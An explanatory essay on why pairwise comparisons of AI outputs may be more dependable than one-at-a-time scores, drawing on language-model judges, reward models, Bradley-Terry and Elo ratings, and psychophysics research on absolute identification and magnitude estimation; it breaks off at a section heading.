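# Why comparing model outputs often works better than scoring them one at a time

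## What it means to score an output and what it means to compare two

People evaluate an AI system's outputs to measure the system or to train it further. A program can check some outputs, such as the answer to a sum, but essays, summaries and advice need a judge, which may be a person or another AI model. Judges commonly give either absolute scores or comparisons. An absolute score, or pointwise score, is a number or grade that a judge gives to one output on its own. A comparison, or pairwise judgment, is a judge's decision about which of two outputs is better after seeing both. Many researchers consider comparisons more dependable than scores, and developers have built much of language model training on that belief.

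Scoring and comparing can disagree about the same outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave a small language model a passage about the video-game series Age of Empires and asked it what the series is. The model produced two answers, one that reworded the passage and one that copied it nearly word for word. Both broke off mid-sentence. Three people scored the reworded answer 4, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 5. The copied answer got 2, 6 and 4, an average of 4. Three other people saw the two answers side by side, and all three preferred the copy.

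Their written reasons help explain the split. The person who gave the copied answer a 2 objected that it merely repeated the passage and was cut short. The people who compared the answers praised the copy for its fuller detail, and none of them complained about the copying. The scorers seem to have judged each answer against the task, while the comparers judged the answers against each other. It isn't obvious which group was right.

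In 58% of 500 pairs, people's scores implied a different preference from the one people stated directly. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that did the same work on about 42,000 pairs, the figure was 59.4%. Both figures include pairs where the scores were tied but one output was preferred, so outright reversals like the Age of Empires case are rarer than these percentages suggest. The mismatched pairs also tended to be close in quality.

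### Language-model judges and reward models

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate the outputs of models or people. It receives a criterion, one or more items and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). Developers use such judges to rank systems, label data and produce feedback for training. They can switch a judge from scoring outputs to comparing them by changing only the prompt.

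*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) uses a typical pair of prompts. The scoring prompt contains an instruction and one response, and the judge model rates how well the response follows the formatting rules in the instruction, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The comparison prompt contains the same instruction and two responses, and the judge answers A, B or C, where C means a tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, because judges often favor a response for its position. For the scores, they averaged the seven numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a response could receive 5.3 as well as 5.

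Developers train a reward model to predict how good an output is. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produces a single number instead of the next word. Developers use that number to pick the best of several candidate answers and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-reward outputs more likely.

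A reward model often combines scores and comparisons. It may be trained on labels of correct and incorrect, on ratings, or on pairs in which somebody preferred one answer. With pairs, training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, so the finished model can give every new answer an absolute score even if people supplied only comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to fit language models to people's preferences, usually works this way. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) similarly assigns comparisons to collecting preferences, and single scores to reward modeling, grading against a rubric and giving feedback to students. Some reward models instead read two answers and output the better one, and a language-model judge also becomes a reward model once a developer trains on its verdicts.

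### Alone or together, order or amount

"Scoring" and "comparing" each combine two choices: whether the judge sees one item or two together, and whether the judge gives an order or an amount. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguished these as "evaluation mode" and "evaluation scale", respectively. Combining the options for each choice gives four kinds of judgment.

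| | The judge sees one item | The judge sees two items together |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is an order | Accept or reject | "A is better" |
| The answer is an amount | A score from 1 to 10 | "A is better by this much" |

Accepting or rejecting an item counts as ordering because it places the item above or below a bar the judge has in mind. A house hunter who turns down everything on the agent's first list must then accept or reject each new house as it comes on the market. Labeling a mathematical solution "correct" or "incorrect" is the same kind of judgment.

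A comparison can also record how much better one output is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) measured this by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse answer didn't address the question at all, and 0.13 for a pair in which both answers were accurate and the better one was just more formal and informative. A plain comparison would have recorded one win in each case.

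Most studies of scoring and comparing compare the bottom left of the table with the top right. They change both choices at once, so a difference in the results could come from either. Hsee and colleagues review a hiring experiment that changes only one. Participants said what salary they would offer a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with high grades. Everybody answered in dollars, so the reversal can only come from whether people saw the candidates together or separately.

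*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways for professional translators to evaluate translations. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or judged which of two was better without marking errors. Error marks convert into a numerical score in both of the first two methods, so comparing those methods can isolate the effect of seeing two translations together. The third method had five options, ranging from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, so it recorded more than which translation was better but less than a numerical difference.

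The distinction between judging items alone and judging them together is also less sharp than the table suggests. As Hsee and colleagues point out, someone who views houses one by one remembers the earlier ones and compares. An examiner halfway through a pile of essays presumably does too. A language-model judge that gets every output in a fresh prompt can't remember the earlier ones, so it comes closer to judging each item alone than most people ever do.

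### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgments of the same items agree. Validity is how well judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error, which varies from one attempt to the next, lowers reliability, while systematic error, which skews judgments in the same direction every time, lowers validity.

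Reliability is easy to measure by repeating the same judgment. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This share varied widely. The verdict never changed for roughly three in ten pairs, while for a similar share of pairs, more than a fifth of runs went against the majority. The study is small and the models are no longer new. Yagubyan also chose answers that were close in quality, which makes inconsistent verdicts more likely than in ordinary use.

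A majority vote over repeated runs makes such a judge more consistent. In Yagubyan's data, a vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But if the judge is biased toward long answers, the vote will pick the long answer more consistently, which makes the method more reliable without making it more valid.

Changing how outputs are judged can also raise validity while lowering reliability. Take 100 pairs of answers in which the better answer is the longer one half the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdicts every time but is right on only 50 pairs. Suppose human readers instead each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two such readers agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), yet each is right on about 70. A majority vote of three readers is right about 78% of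 the time, whereas repeating the rule never improves its accuracy.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that is reliable but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The paper tested how well seven language-model judges could tell whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording and should not have changed the verdict, while others changed what was being claimed and should have changed it. When set to a comparable level of consistency, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the wording edits, which would have passed a test of consistency alone, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits to what was claimed.

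Reliability still limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate, because random error weakens correlations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. A more reliable method is therefore worth having, but its reliability doesn't prove that it is better.

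### From wins and losses to a scale

A pile of comparisons is only a list of wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, turns the list into one quality number per item. It is a close relative of the law of comparative judgment that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. If item A has quality a and item B has quality b, the chance that A wins is

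P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal qualities give 50%, and the chance climbs toward 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have qualities 1.0, 0.4 and 0. The gap between A and B is 0.6, and exp(-0.6) is about 0.55, so A beats B with probability 1/1.55, or about 65%. Similarly, B beats C about 60% of the time and A beats C about 73% of the time. Adding 5 to every quality gives 6.0, 5.4 and 5.0, but the gaps and probabilities stay the same. Doubling the original qualities widens the gap between A and B to 1.2 and raises A's chance of winning to 77%. Win rates therefore determine the distances between items but not the zero point. The zero point is also undetermined in a reward model trained on pairs because, as Liu and colleagues note, the training constrains only the differences between rewards.

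In practice the analyst works backwards from the wins and losses to the qualities that make that record most probable. If A beat B in 65 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap in quality is the natural logarithm of 65/35, about 0.62. The size of the gap can be estimated only because B sometimes won. If A had won all 100, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. With many items, the analyst estimates all the qualities together and can then predict the result for pairs that nobody has judged, as long as some chain of comparisons links them.

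Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are a running estimate of the same kind. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The expected result comes from the Bradley-Terry curve, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Researchers now widely use Elo to rank language models and their outputs, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) also notes.

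The open zero point matters when somebody needs to know whether an output is good enough, not just whether it beats another. Suppose one teacher marks three essays 4, 6 and 7, and a second teacher marks them 6, 8 and 9. The teachers agree on the essays' ordering but differ by two points on their placement on the scale. Comparisons can recover the ordering, but they can't determine the placement unless the set includes an anchor, an item of known or agreed quality. If everyone agrees that answer C in the example above is barely acceptable, then A and B are acceptable too.

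A Bradley-Terry number also pools many judgments, since it draws directly on every comparison the item took part in and indirectly on the others. If a study tests a number built from twenty comparisons per essay against a single mark per essay, its result can't separate the effect of comparing from the effect of pooling.

### The claim and four positions on it

The claim to test is that, when the same judges evaluate the same outputs, comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores and at least as valid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim about human judges, that they can't attach a meaningful number to a paragraph but can reliably tell which of two responses is better. *Who can we trust?* (2026) makes a milder claim about language-model judges, that their comparisons tend to be more stable than their scores and closer to human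 judgment.

Stewart, Brown and Chater argue in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that judgment is comparative by nature, so that even a person labeling a single tone or weight is judging how it differs from the one before. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues attribute the advantage of comparison to the errors it avoids, above all rater severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. Tripathi and colleagues object that comparison magnifies differences unrelated to quality, such as a more confident tone. Whitfill and Slocum object that knowing only which output is better provides too little information, because correcting dangerous medical advice and polishing a sentence both count as one win.

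## People tell stimuli apart far better than they can label them

The main evidence that judgment is comparative by nature comes from tasks much simpler than marking an essay. In an absolute identification task, an experimenter chooses stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. A person hears one tone at a time, in random order, and tries to give its number. The experimenter usually then shows the correct number before playing the next tone. This is a very pure case of absolute scoring, because the person judges one item at a time on a single quality, using a fixed scale, and each item has a right answer.

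People are surprisingly bad at labeling stimuli. In experiments that Irwin Pollack published in 1952, listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Such mistakes happen even when neighboring stimuli are easy to tell apart. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people distinguished two neighboring stimuli almost perfectly when those two were the whole set, but did much worse on the same two within a larger set. In their own experiment with 120 students, listeners nearly always knew whether the pitch had gone up or down from the previous tone, even when they couldn't say which tone they were hearing. Only 1.2% of answers got the direction wrong.

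### The limit in bits

Psychologists measure this limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four takes two bits and among eight takes three, so n bits are enough to choose among 2^n options. A listener who identified sixteen tones perfectly would convey four bits with each answer. In practice, the number of bits per answer rises as the experimenter adds tones, then levels off.

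George Miller, who collected these results in 1956, estimated the limit for pitch at about 2.5 bits, or six tones. His average across many kinds of stimuli, including loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, was 2.6 bits, which is about 6.1 categories, though Miller gave it as roughly 6.5. The values ranged from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line, about three categories, to 3.9 bits for the position of a pointer between two marks, about fifteen. People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches, an exception Miller could not explain.

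Spacing stimuli more widely helps people label them only while neighbors are hard to tell apart. Stewart and colleagues asked people to identify tones from sets of six, eight and ten. When each tone was 6% higher in frequency than the one below, answers conveyed 1.26 bits of information for all three set sizes. With 12% steps, they conveyed between 1.39 and 1.52 bits. A second experiment used ten tones from 200 to 1,490 hertz, in 25% steps. Answers conveyed 1.41 bits, which is no better than with 12% steps and is equivalent to identifying fewer than three tones perfectly.

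A finer response scale doesn't help either. Harold Hake and Wendell Garner asked observers to report a pointer's position, and the reports carried no more information when observers could use any number from 0 to 100 than when they could use only the positions that occurred. Psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer ones add little, and Miller thought the results for pitch supported that hunch.

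If the ear caused the limit, moving the tones further apart should remove it. Stewart and colleagues also point out that similar limits appear for hearing, taste, sight and touch. They conclude that the limit comes from how people turn what they perceive into an answer.

### Judging each stimulus against the last

Donald Laming's 1984 explanation is that people use the differences between successive stimuli, not the magnitude of each stimulus, and judge those differences coarsely. A tone can seem much lower than the last one, lower, equal, higher or much higher. Five equally common answers would convey about 2.3 bits, close to the ceiling for tones. Laming also estimated that people's answers vary about a hundred times more when they assign numbers to sensations (magnitude estimation) than when they tell the same stimuli apart.

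Laming's account explains why the order of the stimuli matters. In a 1982 experiment on loudness, some listeners heard tones that were each at most one step from the previous one. They confused neighboring tones less than listeners who heard a random order. Listeners whose tones always jumped by four steps or more confused them most. But Laming didn't explain why people do better at the ends of the range, or why their answers lean toward the previous stimulus.

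Stewart and colleagues set out to explain all of this with their relative judgment model. In the model, a listener produces an answer in four steps:

1. The listener perceives how far the current tone is from the previous one. The model uses the ratio of the two frequencies, so a rise of 12% counts as the same difference anywhere in the range.
2. Some of the differences between earlier tones leak into this one. Recent differences leak more than old ones.
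3. The listener converts the result into steps on the label scale and adds it to the correct number from the previous trial. If that number was 4 and the new tone seems three steps higher, the answer is 7.
4. The conversion introduces random error, which grows with the number of labels that are still possible. If the new tone is higher than tone 4 in a set of ten, six labels remain, from 5 to 10.

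In short,

answer = last correct label + perceived difference in steps + (labels still possible × random error)

Adding stimuli lowers accuracy because more labels remain possible on a typical trial. Spreading the same number of stimuli over a wider range doesn't raise accuracy, because the listener converts differences between stimuli into label steps. Each step may cover more hertz, but it still moves the answer by one label, and the error in labels is as large as before.

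The formula also gives better performance at the ends of the range. If tone 1 in a set of ten follows tone 2, the listener hears a fall and only one label is possible, but if it follows tone 10, nine labels are possible. Averaged over the ten tones that could come before, 4.6 labels remain possible for tone 1, compared with 6.6 for tone 5. In addition, listeners can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one, whereas they can mistake a middle tone for a higher or lower one.

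To see how earlier trials affect an answer, suppose a listener hears tones 9, 3, 5 and 5, and sees the correct label after each. Suppose also that the listener's sense of each change between tones includes a tenth of the previous change and nothing from older ones. A tenth is close to what Stewart and colleagues estimated from their data.

| Trial | Tone | Change from last tone | Leak from previous change | Labels still possible | Answer before random error |
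|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | -6 | none | 1 to 8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5 | +2 | -0.6 | 4 to 10 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | +0.2 | 5 only | 5.2 |

On trial 3, the big drop from tone 9 to tone 3 makes the rise to tone 5 seem smaller than it was, so the listener is more likely to answer 4. That answer is closer to the previous tone, 3, and further from the one before it, 9. If the sequence had started with tone 1 instead, the answer would have been 5.2. The average over every possible first tone is 4.75, so listeners tend to give tone 5 too low a number when it follows tone 3.

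Real listeners' answers also lean toward the previous stimulus and away from earlier ones. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. They found that listeners were right more than 98% of the time when a tone repeated the one just before it, as on trial 4.

An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater suggests that people label a sound by comparing it with the previous one. It used eight levels of loudness, each of which could be played as a pure tone or a hiss. After a switch from tone to hiss or back, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. A hiss is hard to compare with a tone, which would explain the drop. A competing explanation is that people remember roughly how high or loud each stimulus is and match new ones to those memories, with recent trials only biasing the match. But if so, weakening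 the bias should have made them more accurate.

Stewart and colleagues also gave people false feedback. Nineteen students identified ten tones, and on 5% of trials the "correct" number they saw was off by one. If people choose an answer by adding the difference between the last two tones to the last number they saw, the error should carry over into their next answer. It did, but it moved that answer by only 0.57 of a step on average, instead of the full step the model predicts. The researchers suggest that people sometimes also use the tone from two trials back.

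Lies that confirmed a wrong answer also moved the next answer. If people were matching tones to memories, these lies should have had no effect, because the listener would see nothing to correct. People matching tones to memories might still react to a lie that told them they were wrong, since it could lead them to shift all their labels.

Other evidence suggests that people do keep some absolute memories. In older experiments, researchers changed the loudness of the whole set of sounds from one day to the next, and people's answers leaned toward the labels they had learned the day before, so some memory of loudness must have lasted overnight. Stewart and colleagues accept this, and claim only that such memories are too poor to support labeling or that people don't use them.

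### Objections and replies

The model mispredicts accuracy after large jumps. When tone 10 follows tone 1, nine labels are still possible, but when it follows tone 5, only five are, so the model predicts lower accuracy after the larger jump. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, showed instead that people identifying the lengths of lines were more accurate after the largest jumps than after middling ones. (Scott Brown is not the Gordon Brown who helped write the 2005 paper.) The critics concluded that the model fits the data on average but gets the details wrong.

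Stewart replied the same year in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* and accepted the finding, which appeared in data from four laboratories, two using tones and two using lengths. When Stewart fitted the original model to each person's answers trial by trial instead of to averages, it did produce higher accuracy after the largest jumps, but the increase was too small. The model came closer to the data once Stewart allowed people to use the stimulus from two trials back when it was much nearer to the current one. For example, a listener who heard tones 9, 1 and then 10 would compare the 10 with the 9. This change concedes part of the critics' point because, as Stewart acknowledged, a model that could use any earlier stimulus would in effect have a long-term memory for magnitudes.

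In 2009 Scott Brown, Marley and two colleagues argued that purely relative models fail when the gaps between stimuli are unequal. If sounds at 54, 60 and 62 decibels are labeled 1, 2 and 3, the first two are six decibels apart but the last two are only two apart, so no single rate converts decibels into labels.

Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, answered that people could learn a table of which label goes with each change in loudness from the previous sound. After sound 1, a rise of six decibels means "2" and a rise of eight means "3". After sound 2, a rise of two means "3" and a fall of six means "1". A listener could learn this from differences and feedback without storing how loud any sound is. With such a table, the relative model fitted the data for unequal gaps about as well as its main competitor, with a typical error of 0.066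 against 0.059 in the proportion of correct answers. The dispute is now partly about words, because one side calls the table relative knowledge and the other calls it a long-term memory of the set.

In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) tested the model more directly by asking people to make the judgments it assumes. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many steps each was from the one before, from 0 to 7, ignoring direction. On the larger jumps, they did no better than chance (12.5%). When the same line appeared twice in a row, they were right only 35% of the time, though people who label stimuli usually do very well on repeats. It therefore seems unlikely that people label stimuli by judging how far each is from the last.

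Guest and colleagues also gave a different group of students two tasks with lines of eight lengths. In one, the students labeled single lines, and in the other, they looked for the match to a central line among eight lines arranged in a circle. They did better with the shortest and longest lines in both tasks, although the exact patterns differed. The researchers take this as a sign that people label a line by comparing it with remembered examples of the whole set. That inference is weaker than the result for jumps, because two tasks can produce similar curves for different reasons.

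The jump task also differed somewhat from the process in the model. People had to state the difference explicitly, while the process in the model may be something they do without noticing. The feedback gave only the size of the jump, so people never learned where on the scale the last line had been. Guest and colleagues mention both problems but doubt that either explains the poor result for repeats.

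The 1.2% figure from Stewart and colleagues makes the result for jumps look less damaging to comparison in general. Their listeners almost never got the direction of a change wrong, whereas the students in the jump task were poor at judging its size. The stimuli differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that people are good at perceiving which of two things is greater and bad at saying by how much. That would support asking judges which output is better, but not how many points better it is.

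Some later models, such as the one in Brown, Marley and colleagues' *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification* (2008), combine the two views by including both memory for recent stimuli and memory for the whole set. In this model, people usually judge where a stimulus falls between the two ends of the range, but on some trials they use the previous stimulus in place of one end. To fit the data on line lengths, the model needed this substitution on 62.5% of trials, which Guest and colleagues think is far too many. The model can also reproduce the effect of false feedback if feedback helps people keep the ends of the range in mind, so the false-feedback experiment is no longer decisive evidence for purely relative judgment.

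Chandrasekaran, Srinivasan and Srivastava propose in *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification* that people remember past comparisons instead of magnitudes. They observe that if people stored a magnitude for each stimulus, adding new stimuli at one end of a set wouldn't change how they label those at the other end, but it does. This effect is easy to explain if people use only differences from the last stimulus, but then it is hard to explain why a large gap in the middle of a set makes the stimuli around it easier to identify. Stored magnitudes explain the effect of the gap easily, while their own model needs an extra assumption to deal with it.

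People therefore probably do use some lasting knowledge of the scale when they label things, contrary to the strongest version of the relative view. The critics don't deny the labeling limit or the influence of recent trials, but they disagree about the causes.

### From tones to texts

Essays and model outputs differ in many ways, which should raise the limit. In the studies Miller collected, people conveyed 3.25 bits about the position of a point on a line, but 4.6 bits about the position of a dot in a square, which varies in two directions. With sounds that varied in six ways, they conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 kinds of sound, though they judged each property less accurately than when it varied alone. A reader can probably sort essays into far more than six kinds. But an overall grade combines all those differences into a single scale, and we can't tell from experiments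 with tones how many levels of overall quality a reader can reliably identify.

The advantage of comparison may also shrink when people judge answers instead of tones. An experimenter can measure which of two tones is higher, and listeners hear it directly. Deciding which of two answers is better can mean weighing accuracy against clarity, and careful readers may weigh them differently. An error rate as low as 1.2% is therefore unlikely for answers.

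A comparison with two possible answers conveys at most one bit, so a limit of two or three bits per score doesn't make one comparison more informative than one score. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so even with no mistakes, it takes at least 22 comparisons to guarantee finding the right one. Comparison is attractive because each judgment may be easier to get right, and an analyst can combine as many judgments as the budget allows.

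The lack of feedback matters more. Listeners in these experiments usually learn the right answer within a second, but examiners and people who rate model outputs rarely learn it. Stewart and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people treat their own last answer as if it were correct. When they simulated this with ten tones, the information each answer conveyed about the current tone fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits, while the information it carried over from the previous answer rose from 0.05 to 0.82 bits.

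If essay marking works in a similar way, a mark could depend as much on the previous mark as on the essay. This is a guess, since examiners can also refer to written criteria and sample essays, but exam researchers have built on Laming's argument. Seeing two essays side by side would at least give the examiner a reference chosen on purpose, instead of whichever essay came before.

This explanation doesn't apply to a language-model judge that scores each output in a fresh prompt, so if its scores are worse than its comparisons, there must be another cause.

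## Whether numbers given to sensations measure anything

People might label tones badly because they have to use a fixed set of labels. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation, in which people choose their own numbers and try to make them proportional to how strong each stimulus seems. Hanover College describes the basic procedure as having a participant give a number for the intensity of each stimulus. Often the experimenter first presents a reference stimulus, the modulus, and gives it a value such as 20. A stimulus that seems twice as strong should then get a 40.

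Stevens took these numbers to be direct reports of amounts. If that is right, people can judge a single item without comparing it with anything, and the problems with absolute scores may come from the scales that judges usually have to use. Such numbers would also give more information than comparisons, because a 40 and a 20 show which item is greater and by how much.

### The power law

In 1957 Stevens proposed that the strength of a sensation is a power of the strength of the stimulus:

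S = k × I^b

Here S is the sensation, I is the physical intensity, k depends on the units, and the exponent b differs from one sense to another. Sensation grows more slowly than the stimulus when b is below 1 and faster when b is above 1. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* gives line length as a case where b is 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long.

Loudness has an exponent, b, of about 0.3. By the standard rule, which Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) cite, loudness doubles with every increase of 10 decibels, which is a tenfold increase in physical intensity. So 10^b = 2, and b = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. A rise from 55 to 95 decibels multiplies the intensity by 10,000 but the loudness by only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

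Stevens also had evidence from a task without numbers. In cross-modality matching, a person adjusts a stimulus in one sense until it seems as strong as a stimulus in another, for example by making a light as bright as a sound is loud. The power law predicts that the exponent of the matching curve should be the ratio of the two exponents that people's numbers gave. If loudness has an exponent of 0.3 and line length has an exponent of 1, people who match lines to sounds should double the line for every 10 decibels, since both changes double the sensation. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, list several experiments that found the predicted ratio, including ones that matched loudness to line length and pain to the strength of a handgrip. They describe direct tests as relatively few, however.

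These matches show that people's numbers are more consistent across senses than one would expect if the numbers were arbitrary. But they test only the ratio of the exponents. If everyone's numbers were the square of the sensation, the true exponents for loudness and line length would be 0.15 and 0.5 instead of 0.3 and 1, but the ratio would still be 0.3 and the matches would come out the same. The law may also describe groups better than individuals. According to *What are we estimating* (2016), power laws seem to fit data better when researchers combine many people's answers.

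### Amounts or ratios

The psychologists David Krantz (1972) and Roger Shepard (1981) argued for a different interpretation of the same data, called relation theory. In this theory, people perceive ratios between stimuli, never the magnitude of a single stimulus, and the numbers they give express those ratios. In the rival mapping theory, each stimulus produces a sensation of a certain size, which people match to a number or to a sensation from another sense.

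Suppose a listener calls one sound 10 and the next one 30. According to mapping theory, the listener judged how loud each sound was and chose a number to fit it. According to relation theory, the 10 was arbitrary, and the 30 followed because the second sound seemed three times as loud as the first. Relation theory can also explain matching across senses. A person who makes a light match a sound could be matching the ratio between this light and an earlier one to the ratio between this sound and an earlier one, so Stevens's matching evidence can't show which theory is right.

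A stimulus with no obvious point of comparison, such as a sound, is more informative. If people perceive amounts, different groups should give the same sound roughly the same number, regardless of which sound they heard first or the range of sounds they heard. If people perceive only ratios to other sounds in the experiment, they can choose any number for the first sound, and their later numbers should depend on that choice.

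Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, collected evidence that people do attach stable numbers to single sensations. Two laboratories had independently asked small groups of listeners to rate tones without a reference, and got about the same numbers for the same tones. When listeners were given a reference, their ratings followed it for tones of similar loudness, but for much louder or softer tones they drifted toward the numbers people give without a reference. In an experiment by Lawrence Ward, listeners learned at the start that one tone was a 10. They kept hearing the tone without its label, and by the end they rated it 2.08 on average, almost exactly the number it gets without a reference.

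Zwislocki and Goodman also tested children aged five and six, who knew no fractions and no numbers above 99, on the lengths of lines. They concluded that people have a settled sense of how big a number is before they turn six, perhaps from counting objects. However, adult listeners who were new to magnitude estimation started with numbers that later seemed too large to them, and used smaller ones with practice.

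This evidence counts against a version of relation theory in which people compare each stimulus only with others in the experiment. It is weaker evidence against a version in which they also compare it with things they remember from everyday life. Most people have heard similar sounds and counted similar collections of objects, so they could share standards without perceiving amounts directly. Groups can also have medians and averages that agree even when their individual members' judgments differ.

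In *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, Stewart and Chater questioned whether people have even a single scale of loudness. They played a tone in one ear and a hiss in the other, and asked 32 students which was louder. The students were more likely to choose the hiss if the previous pair was a loud hiss and a quiet tone. If loudness were one scale independent of the kind of sound, the previous sounds should have affected the tone and the hiss equally. But when the tone and hiss switched ears between trials, the effect shrank to about the level of the control trials. The effect may therefore come from an early stage of hearing, before the listener makes any judgment. The experiment also shows that recent stimuli can influence direct comparisons, not only scores.

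### Do doubling and tripling make six?

Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist, found a way to test the numbers without settling what people perceive. In Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, the assumption behind Stevens's method has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a listener who makes a tone "three times as loud" really triples its loudness. In the weak form, the words "three times" correspond to some fixed ratio for that listener, but it need not be 3. As a formula,

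loudness of the new tone = f(p) × loudness of the reference

where p is the number in the instruction and f(p) is the ratio the listener actually produces.

Narens's 1996 theory gives testable conditions for the weak and strong forms. Commutativity means that doubling a tone's loudness and then tripling the result leads to the same tone as tripling first and then doubling. With some technical assumptions, this is enough for the weak form. The strong form also needs multiplicativity, which means that doubling and then tripling leads to the same tone as a single instruction to make the reference six times as loud.

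A listener might take "twice" to mean a ratio of 2.5, "three times" to mean 4 and "six times" to mean 7. Doubling and then tripling the loudness would multiply it by 2.5 × 4 = 10, as would tripling and then doubling it, so commutativity holds. But if asked directly for six times the loudness, the listener would multiply it by only 7, so multiplicativity fails. The listener is consistent, but anyone who took the number words literally would get the wrong amounts.

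Real listeners behaved much like this one. Ellermeier and Faulhammer had ten people, including themselves, adjust a tone until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a reference. On other trials, the reference was a tone the person had already set, so they could triple a doubled tone or double a tripled one. Everyone made each adjustment 15 times. Starting from a tone of 40 decibels, one typical listener reached an average of 86.5 decibels by doubling and then tripling, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling. When asked to make the tone six times as loud, the same listener set it to 81.9 decibels.

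For the seven people whose averages the researchers pooled, the two-step settings exceeded the "six times" setting by about 5 decibels, or about five times the smallest difference a listener can notice. They also exceeded the "seven times" setting by 3.5 to 4 decibels. To test whether a small bias entering twice in the two-step settings could explain this, two listeners repeated the task with an extra step. They matched the reference tone first, then made the result six times as loud, and the gap remained.

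A parallel experiment by Matthias Peißner (1999) tested brightness. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum later asked 20 people to compare sensations across senses, for example by making a sound three times as loud as a light was bright.

| Study | What people adjusted | Commutativity held | Multiplicativity held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellermeier and Faulhammer | Loudness | 17 of 19 tests | 1 of 17 tests |
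| Peißner | Brightness | 8 of 11 people | 1 of 10 people |
| Ellermeier and colleagues | Loudness and brightness, crossing between them | 33 of 40 tests | 23 of 40 tests |

The results in the bottom row are less certain than they look, because a test counted as passed if the researchers found no significant difference, and many tests had too little data to give strong evidence either way. *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness* reports a larger replication, which found stronger evidence both for and against commutativity in individual people but no clear result for the group.

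Karin Zimmer's 2005 experiments asked listeners to produce fractions of a loudness instead of multiples. Listeners again seemed to produce consistent ratios, but these didn't match the fractions in the instructions. Zimmer then looked for a rule that would convert each listener's number words into true ratios, with words for larger numbers always giving larger ratios. For most of the seven listeners, no such rule worked.

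The numbers are therefore hard to correct. If people simply squared their sensations, or raised them to any other power, multiplicativity would still hold, because 2^b × 3^b = 6^b, so the failures must come from some other distortion. The direction of that distortion also varies with the task. People who adjusted loudness alone usually set "six times" too low compared with doubling and tripling, while people who moved between sound and light tended to set it too high.

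Chains of adjustments can also help test mapping theory. Suppose a listener makes a light twice as bright as a tone is loud, then makes another tone three times as loud as the light is bright. If each stimulus has an amount on one common scale, doubling and then tripling the loudness without the light should produce the same final tone. Ellermeier et al. tested both methods with 13 people, and the final tones typically differed. They suggest that people may still use a common scale but choose different internal reference points when they move between senses. That explanation keeps the common scale only by making each judgment depend on a reference, which brings it closer to relation theory.

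### Ratios or differences

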